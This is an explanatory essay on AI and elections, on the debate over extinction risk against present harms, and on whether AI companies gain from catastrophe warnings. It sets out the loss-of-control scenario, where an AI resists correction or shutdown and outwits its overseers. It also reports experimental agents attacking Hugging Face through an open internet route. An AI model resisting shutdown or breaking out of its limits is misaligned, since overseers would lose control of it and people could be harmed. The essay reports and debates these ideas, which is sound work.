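The calculation is very different if the persuader already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and a company that made its product slightly favour one party would reach them in conversations where no opponent could reply. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. There is no evidence that this changed any votes, but it shows how easily a few lines of text can alter what a chatbot tells all its users.

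Campaigns are also trying to influence chatbots from outside. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has a service that tracks what language models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative organisation that studies which sources the models cite.

On present evidence, conversation with chatbots is the part of election manipulation that could plausibly become the largest. Chatbots have improved since these studies, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found them more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Nobody has yet traced a changed election result to a chatbot.

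### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots' mistakes about voting are much easier to document. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published an analysis of how seven AI services answered questions about the midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

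In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a necessary step. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

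When Spanish speakers asked how to vote, they were also more likely to get a refusal, an error or no answer (32% of responses, compared with 14% for the same questions in English).

NPR covered the analysis the day before the election and added its own test (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Its testers posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the testers claimed to be in a hurry or pressed a little more, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

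Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies:

- Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit did part of its research through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar answers. Anthropic also said that Claude's candidate lists only matched the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's instructions.
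- OpenAI objected that the experiment was meant to draw out a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.
- Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.
- Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, now the parent company of Grok, did not respond.

OpenAI has a point about the candidate lists. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week of September, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. But ordinary questions about voting are much more common, need no trick, and increase on Election Day, when a mistake would be hardest to correct. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app that day were about elections or voting.

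Other tests also found many errors. The Washington Post had six chatbots produce voter guides for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

This evidence doesn't show how many people lost their vote. Some who asked a chatbot will have checked the answer, and others might have got bad information from a relative or an old web page if they hadn't asked. The errors need not favour either party, so even a large number of them could leave the result unchanged. But someone who arrives a day late to vote because of a chatbot's error is harmed regardless of who wins.

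Companies can also reduce this harm. Giving correct answers is hard because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, deadlines, polling places and postal voting rules differ between states and thousands of local areas, and they change with each election. Still, ChatGPT made far fewer mistakes than Claude on the same questions, so a high error rate was not inevitable. A company could also send people to the official website whenever they ask about a deadline. Companies had reason to expect the problem, because Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had described a 2024 test in which expert reviewers rated about half of chatbots' answers inaccurate.

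### Can the warnings do harm?

Sceptics of the deepfake panic worry that exaggerated alarm will make people distrust everything. A voter who keeps hearing that any recording could be fake has an excuse to ignore a real one that embarrasses her favourite candidate. Politicians can use the same excuse. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people had been there.

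Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These made people less likely to believe false statements but also more doubtful of true ones.

However, the fakes themselves can also cause distrust, and staying silent about them would not solve that. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts said that voters would begin to doubt what was real as AI advertisements spread. Chatbots are not much help in identifying fakes either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of chatbots at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise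 AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that the lack of a decisive case so far does not mean there won't be one. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed how people used the tools of 2024, before the large persuasion experiments and before American campaigns spent heavily on AI advertisements. A decisive case would also be hard to recognise. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared to capture the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost by about five points, and we still don't know whether the recording made any difference, because ballots do not record why people voted as they did.

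This is a good reason to keep measuring, but the same could be said of almost any danger that has not yet materialised, so it isn't enough to put elections ahead of other harms. The evidence does not support calling election manipulation the largest harm from AI today, but it does justify demanding now that companies test their chatbots' answers about voting and correct them before the next election. That work would be worth doing even if no deepfake ever changed a result.

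Critics can also warn about deepfakes without teaching people to distrust everything. In Ireland, the useful message was that the bulletin was fake and Connolly was still on the ballot. Voters could check this, whereas a general warning that people can no longer trust what they see would have left them less sure about real bulletins too.

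## Is human extinction the main issue or a distraction from present harms?

Critics who put extinction first point out that humanity could not recover from it. A country where a deepfake influenced an election can vote again a few years later, and the survivors of a war or a pandemic can rebuild and take more care next time. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, and future generations would never be born.

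That explains why extinction would be the worst thing AI could do, but even an enormous disaster can deserve little attention if it is practically impossible. So the case for putting extinction first also needs evidence that it could happen.

### How likely do AI researchers think it is?

The warnings of September 2026 came from people who had worked on AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

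Three worried people might not be typical, so both sides often cite surveys. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In late 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some of them gave very large numbers. Across the survey's questions about this risk, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

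These numbers are opinions, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. The answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' median forecast dates for "full automation of labor" and for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person differed by more than 69 years. The answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk between 40% and 60%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

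Grace has led the survey four times since 2016 and argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Even a perfect survey would be limited, though, because expertise in training neural networks doesn't give people any special knowledge of how societies collapse or how wars end.

Other surveys, with different questions, have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says her team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them and found "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. But in November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development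 of the most advanced AI.

These findings could all be right. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still mention misinformation first when asked what worries her, because she expects it to happen. Someone can also want a slowdown because of unemployment. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents thought six other scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

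A study from late 2025 put present and future risks on one list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The 272 participants judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions, five still did:

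- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralisation of power

But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause that large a financial loss. The result supports worrying about large harms from AI, several of which have already begun on a smaller scale, but it provides very little evidence about extinction.

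### Losing control as an unintended consequence

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways in which AI could wipe out humanity. One is misuse or an accident, most likely involving biological or chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead, some possibly deadlier than any known. The other is loss of control, which gets more attention. The usual account goes like this:

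1. People give an AI system a goal that differs slightly from what they want. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat.
2. The system adopts some further goals because they help with almost any task. It can't finish its work if someone switches it off, for example, so it has a reason to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence.
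3. The system becomes able to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier, until it is far more capable than people.
4. People notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it. It resists, because a system with a new goal would not achieve the old one.
5. By this time it can predict what they will try and stop them.

Nobody in this story wants the outcome, so it is unintended. But people have been describing it in detail for years, so it is also foreseen, like the factory owner's pollution.

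Sceptics dispute different steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a superintelligent system, but argue that it would depend on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs, and so would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, and people could stop at each stage.

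Swoboda and colleagues find this unconvincing because a superintelligence is, by definition, much better than people at planning and persuasion, and would probably find a way to get what it needed. They have a point, but their argument depends heavily on that definition. If you assume a machine can outwit anyone at anything, no obstacle will seem large enough to stop it. Intervening before such a machine exists is much more promising, and people who fear extinction mostly agree. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was an attempt to do so.

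In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually. But he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person, which is much harder than killing a great many. This is a good objection to the word "extinction", but a weaker one to "existential risk", which also covers a world where people survive and permanently lose control of their future.

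Other critics care less about whether the story is plausible than about who gets blamed in it. The main example in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that a report OpenAI commissioned described the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but never the company as an investigator with ethical duties. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, like Newport, blamed the company, whose engineers had left a route to the internet open.

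Grammar may contribute to this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even "ChatGPT says" invites readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. "The model escaped" does so more strongly, and it omits the engineer who failed to secure the system.

However, the loss-of-control story doesn't have to excuse companies. It begins with a person who chose the wrong goal, as King Midas did, and who is responsible for the result. The experts in the Delphi study rated dangerous capabilities among the worst risks, but they still assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. A critic who fears losing control can easily say "OpenAI built a system it could not contain", but shortening this to "the AI got out" leaves out the company.

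### What the distraction argument claims

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other to build it, which helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. They also thought that it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

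Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, focused on regulators. They argued that AI companies produced unreliable research about imaginary dangers, which people worried about extinction then cited to governments. Their example of the result was the set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called "toothless" and criticized for hinting at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real risks. Part of their case was that language models cannot reason and only produce plausible text, a claim that is much harder to defend now than it was then. But most of the present harms they listed do not depend on that claim. A wrongful arrest, for example, is just as wrong if the software behind it can reason.

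Richards and colleagues give the clearest explanation of how a distraction would work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also focus on what others focus on, so a frightening subject can crowd out others even if nobody plans it. Rules meant to prevent extinction may also conflict with efforts to reduce present harms. For example, a government that feared a runaway AI might restrict the publication of models and training data, which would make it harder for outsiders to check those models for bias and easier for a few companies to keep a monopoly. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop.

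The September 2026 versions of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms blame different things. Marcus believes the warnings are sincere, but that their main effect has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear "this could kill us all" and invest more. Whether companies encourage this is a separate question. Ball worries that the warnings could create a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intended it. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-made child abuse images and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

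Marcetic argues in Jacobin that we should investigate rogue agents and worry about superintelligence, but that people are too fixated on a future catastrophe to notice the damage that error-prone AI is doing now. He cites a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials realised that the analyst's report was nonsense.

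The chatbot's mistake is an odd example of a present harm, because nobody was hurt, and it frightens people because it could have led to a war between two nuclear powers. It shows that an ordinary chatbot error can be dangerous on a very large scale without any superintelligence. Someone who spent the year trying to prevent such mistakes would be hard to assign to either side of this debate.

### Do the premises hold?

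Critics usually make the distraction argument in a newspaper column or an interview, so it tends to be short of detail. Swoboda and colleagues tried to write it out in full:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussions of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
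   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposals for new laws on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so their replies should be checked carefully.

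They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains the growth more simply, since its release excited investors and also made people worry about extinction. This is probably right about 2023. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of the kind Marcus describes, but the burden is on him to show that investors would have spent less without the warnings about extinction.

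In reply to the argument about executives, Swoboda and colleagues say that academics and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction, and that powerful companies dominate policy debates in every industry. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. This comparison shows that executives can get politicians' attention without talking about extinction, but talking about it may still help them.

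Their evidence about companies is the weakest. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. But any company will apologise when its product embarrasses it in public. To find out whether companies steer discussion towards the future, you would have to compare what they say to legislators about extinction with what they say about present harms such as discrimination.

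They have a better reply to the claim that warnings about extinction distract political leaders. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Later examples include the American law on removing intimate images and the bans on nudification tools in Minnesota and the EU, all passed while warnings about extinction were in the news. If those warnings were stopping governments from acting on present harms, these measures would be hard to explain.

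On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues say that attention is not always zero-sum, because interest in one danger of a technology can lead people to ask about others. They admit there are some trade-offs. For example, a team that removes racist material from training data may be doing nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Their version of the argument also leaves out the simplest reason to expect a distraction, the limits on time and money that Richards and colleagues cite. A critic could give up all four effects and still believe that every hour a parliamentary committee spends on superintelligence could have gone to chatbots and children. Answering her requires finding out what the committee would otherwise have done with that hour.

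### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test of the argument is a study of the public, Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second group read about AI's immediate risks, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

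Depending on the experiment, the participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

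| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
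| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will probably produce a few significant results by chance. All three results that remained significant after the adjustment were increases. The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously and, in the first study, also made them more concerned about immediate harms.

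The result that supports the distraction argument comes from the second study, where people who had read headlines about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less (−0.42). After the adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, which means that a difference at least that large would turn up about 5% of the time if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the result for missing that threshold so narrowly.

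The third study is better evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. It had more participants and found a slightly positive effect on ratings of impact, and the published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in the second study rated one statement of each kind, while people in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if the effect exists, it is probably small.

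The experiments are convincing about what they measured, but the paper's title claims more. Survey respondents can give two worries a high score because they don't have to choose between them. A foundation with one grant to award does have to choose, and so does a legislature with a week left before the summer. The experiments also don't show what a busy expert will study next year.

When a newspaper editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about nudification apps, readers never see the second story. The experiments do not test this effect either, because nobody removed another article to make room for the ones about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after a handful of headlines, and several years of such headlines might have a different effect.

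### Laws, grants and newspapers

The evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on data that Grunewald collected in 2023. Grunewald, an AI governance researcher who says he is closer to the safety side, looked at what happened to attention and funding for present harms after news coverage of extinction surged that spring.

Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the ethics organisations he checked went up. He then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics, he could not distinguish the first effect from zero. More interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. He admits that his statistical model leaves things out and calls this weak evidence.

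Foundations continued to fund work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. That November, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on such work.

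These figures are good evidence that support for work on present harms didn't collapse. They don't show whether support would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, because ChatGPT had increased interest in every question about AI. Grunewald's data also stop at the end of 2023, and foundations take months to approve a grant, so the data may miss some effects on funding.

His own evidence includes one case that fits the distraction argument. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. This is a sensible reason for a summit to focus on global dangers, but it is little comfort to people whose own governments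 are doing nothing about bias.

In 2024, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued that the British summit and a similar G7 process had overemphasised technical safety and catastrophe, although researchers had already documented a great deal of discrimination, exploitation of workers and environmental damage. They called the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative ones.

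A more recent example of such a gap is that the EU's code of practice makes addressing non-consensual sexual images optional, though they harm people now. But this gap may have little to do with talk of extinction. A code that prioritises dangers to many people at once would probably leave out sexual images even if nobody worried about superintelligence.

In the news, extinction sometimes clearly gets more attention than present harms. Hubinger's post about his 10% estimate had been viewed 37 million times when Marcus quoted it. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, told Ball that such claims get huge coverage because they appeal to primal fears. But the warnings also prompted Ball, Marcus and Marcetic to write about present harms that month. Some of their readers would not otherwise have opened an article about AI and fraud.

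The available evidence doesn't support the claim that concern about extinction has generally taken laws, money or public concern away from present harms. It doesn't rule out smaller distractions in particular places, such as an international summit or a week of television news. Critics who suspect such a distraction could make a much stronger case by naming the bill that failed or the grant that went elsewhere.

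### How unlikely must a disaster be before we can ignore it?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made a mistake about risk, whether or not talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The main principle of *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they examine everyone with chest pain, even though most of them are not having a heart attack.

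His example of what happens when people ignore it is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers warned that rubber seals in the rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the true risk was closer to 1 in 100.

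Price suggests a stricter standard than NASA's for a danger to the whole species. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. The median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey is 500,000 times higher. Even if Ball is right to complain that such numbers have no basis, and the researchers' estimate was a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

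Someone who wants to dismiss the danger of human extinction has to be extraordinarily confident, which is hard when leading researchers disagree. Price says this puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the risk aside than on people who want to investigate it. In criminal trials, too, the prosecution has to prove much more than the defence because a wrongful conviction is so bad.

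The obvious worry is that anyone could use this principle to demand attention by inventing a horrible enough disaster. Richards and colleagues compare the argument to Pascal's wager, the idea that you should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They point out that we don't live like this, since we spend fairly little on stopping asteroids even though one could wipe us out.

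Price replies that the wager is about tiny probabilities and that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. The asteroid comparison helps his case. Astronomers have searched the sky for large asteroids and worked out where many of them are going, which is one reason we can spend so little on them. Nobody has done anything as reassuring for AI. Richards and colleagues also want some research on extinction to continue, so the practical disagreement is about how much.

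The principle requires us to investigate a possible catastrophe and not rule it out on a hunch, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between that risk and present harms. It doesn't require a charity for abused women to change its work, and Price himself wants one community that deals with both short-term and long-term risks. To decide how much to spend on each, we would also have to compare the size of the harms and what an extra pound could achieve.

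His argument therefore counts heavily against the headline in *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about the subject, but it has much less force against Ethan Mollick, who said we should obviously worry about the apocalypse and complained only that it was getting all the attention.

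## Do AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe?

Warnings about extinction do not seem to have stopped governments from acting on present harms, but they could still benefit the companies that issue them. Critics have suspected this since 2023, when the heads of three AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The events of September 2026 gave these critics much more to argue about.

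### From a resignation to a lawsuit

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. The 27-year-old had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

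Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of extinction above 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He still believed the company was trying its best.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's experimental agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

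1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct. None of them proposed stopping. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed a coordinated slowdown. AI shares fell on Monday, and by Friday a group of customers had sued.

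### Criticism that feeds on hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly targeting outsiders, such as scholars and film-makers who had accepted social media companies' boasts about controlling people's behaviour and changed only the tone, from excited to horrified. An advertising company has little reason to object when a critic calls its adverts irresistible. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel about AI, expressed the suspicion more crudely, saying that people who say a technology could ruin us all are selling something.

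To call a warning criti-hype, a critic has to show that it exaggerates what the technology can do. An accurate warning may still help a company, but it isn't hype. Exaggeration has become harder to show as AI has improved, although an extremely capable system can still be nowhere near able to wipe out humanity.

Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He starts by asking, as many people did that month, why anyone would keep building a machine that they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He answers that "the risk is the justification", since the argument for building it is that worse people will if conscientious people don't. A warning of extinction therefore implies that the speaker's work is supremely important and deserves a vast share of society's money. Seymour notes that such fears were part of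 the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion about goals. When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are describing a pattern in its output. He accuses them of then treating the pattern as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This part of his argument is weaker. A thermostat has no inner life, but it still turns on the heating, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they "wanted" anything. Safety depends on whether the pattern continues in new situations.

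Lennard prefers not to speculate about what anyone believes. She points out how convenient the warnings were for the executives, and adds that the same people probably profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball asks why posts by Coxon, a junior researcher, caused such a panic when Nick Bostrom had made a similar case in a 2014 book. Ball thinks the public was ready to believe Coxon because the industry had set the terms of the debate for years and had cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things nobody else can understand. When such men predict disaster, journalists assume they must know best. Ball's example is Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball suspects that the men of Silicon Valley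 now believe the myth themselves.

Ball is right that journalists should have asked Hubinger how he got from the state of his research to a probability of extinction. But insiders know some things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. Reporters would have learned more by asking about those tests than by accepting or dismissing his number.

### Three ways a warning could pay

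Critics who say that AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe often combine several claims. They may mean that the warnings advertise the product, because a system that could cause a catastrophe sounds capable enough for ordinary business tasks, or that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. They may also mean regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain them. For example, a rule that every company must pay $10 million for a safety audit would cost a company with sales of $50 billion 0.02% of those sales, but would cost a start-up with sales of $20 million half.

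These claims predict different things.

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Investors and customers respond well, and companies prefer dangers that make AI look powerful to ones that make it look unreliable | Money leaves the industry after a warning |
| Warnings draw attention from present harms | Companies warn more when they are in trouble over present harms, and try to steer legislators towards the future | Companies warn just as much when nobody is complaining |
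| Warnings bring rules that shut out rivals | Companies that warn also lobby for strict rules, and smaller rivals object | Companies that warn oppose strict rules, or ask for weak ones |

The claims are also in tension with each other. Investors may buy shares if they hear that AI is enormously powerful, but may sell them if they hear that the government should slow it down. A company that wants legislators to ignore chatbots' effects on children takes a risk by inviting them to regulate AI at all. A critic could still believe two of the three claims, or think that different companies have different motives.

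The claim about present harms is the hardest to test, because nobody outside the companies knows why they issued their warnings when they did. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers was growing. But Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face explain the timing at least as well, and some campaign against AI would have been under way in almost any month of 2026.

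### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks all three stories are clearly false. He makes two main arguments from evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

He begins with experts who don't work for AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who didn't work for a big company, began campaigning the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him shares worth $2 million.

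Alexander concludes that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies. His evidence shows that many people who aren't paid by AI companies are worried, but he has no matching survey of company staff to show that the two groups are equally worried.

His other argument is about history. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 records Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Anthropic and OpenAI did not exist then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and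 win.

This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears or his plan in 2026 to help Anthropic sell shares. We can infer less from it about Altman and Musk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says and that the other two do not.

### Why an honest warning can still pay

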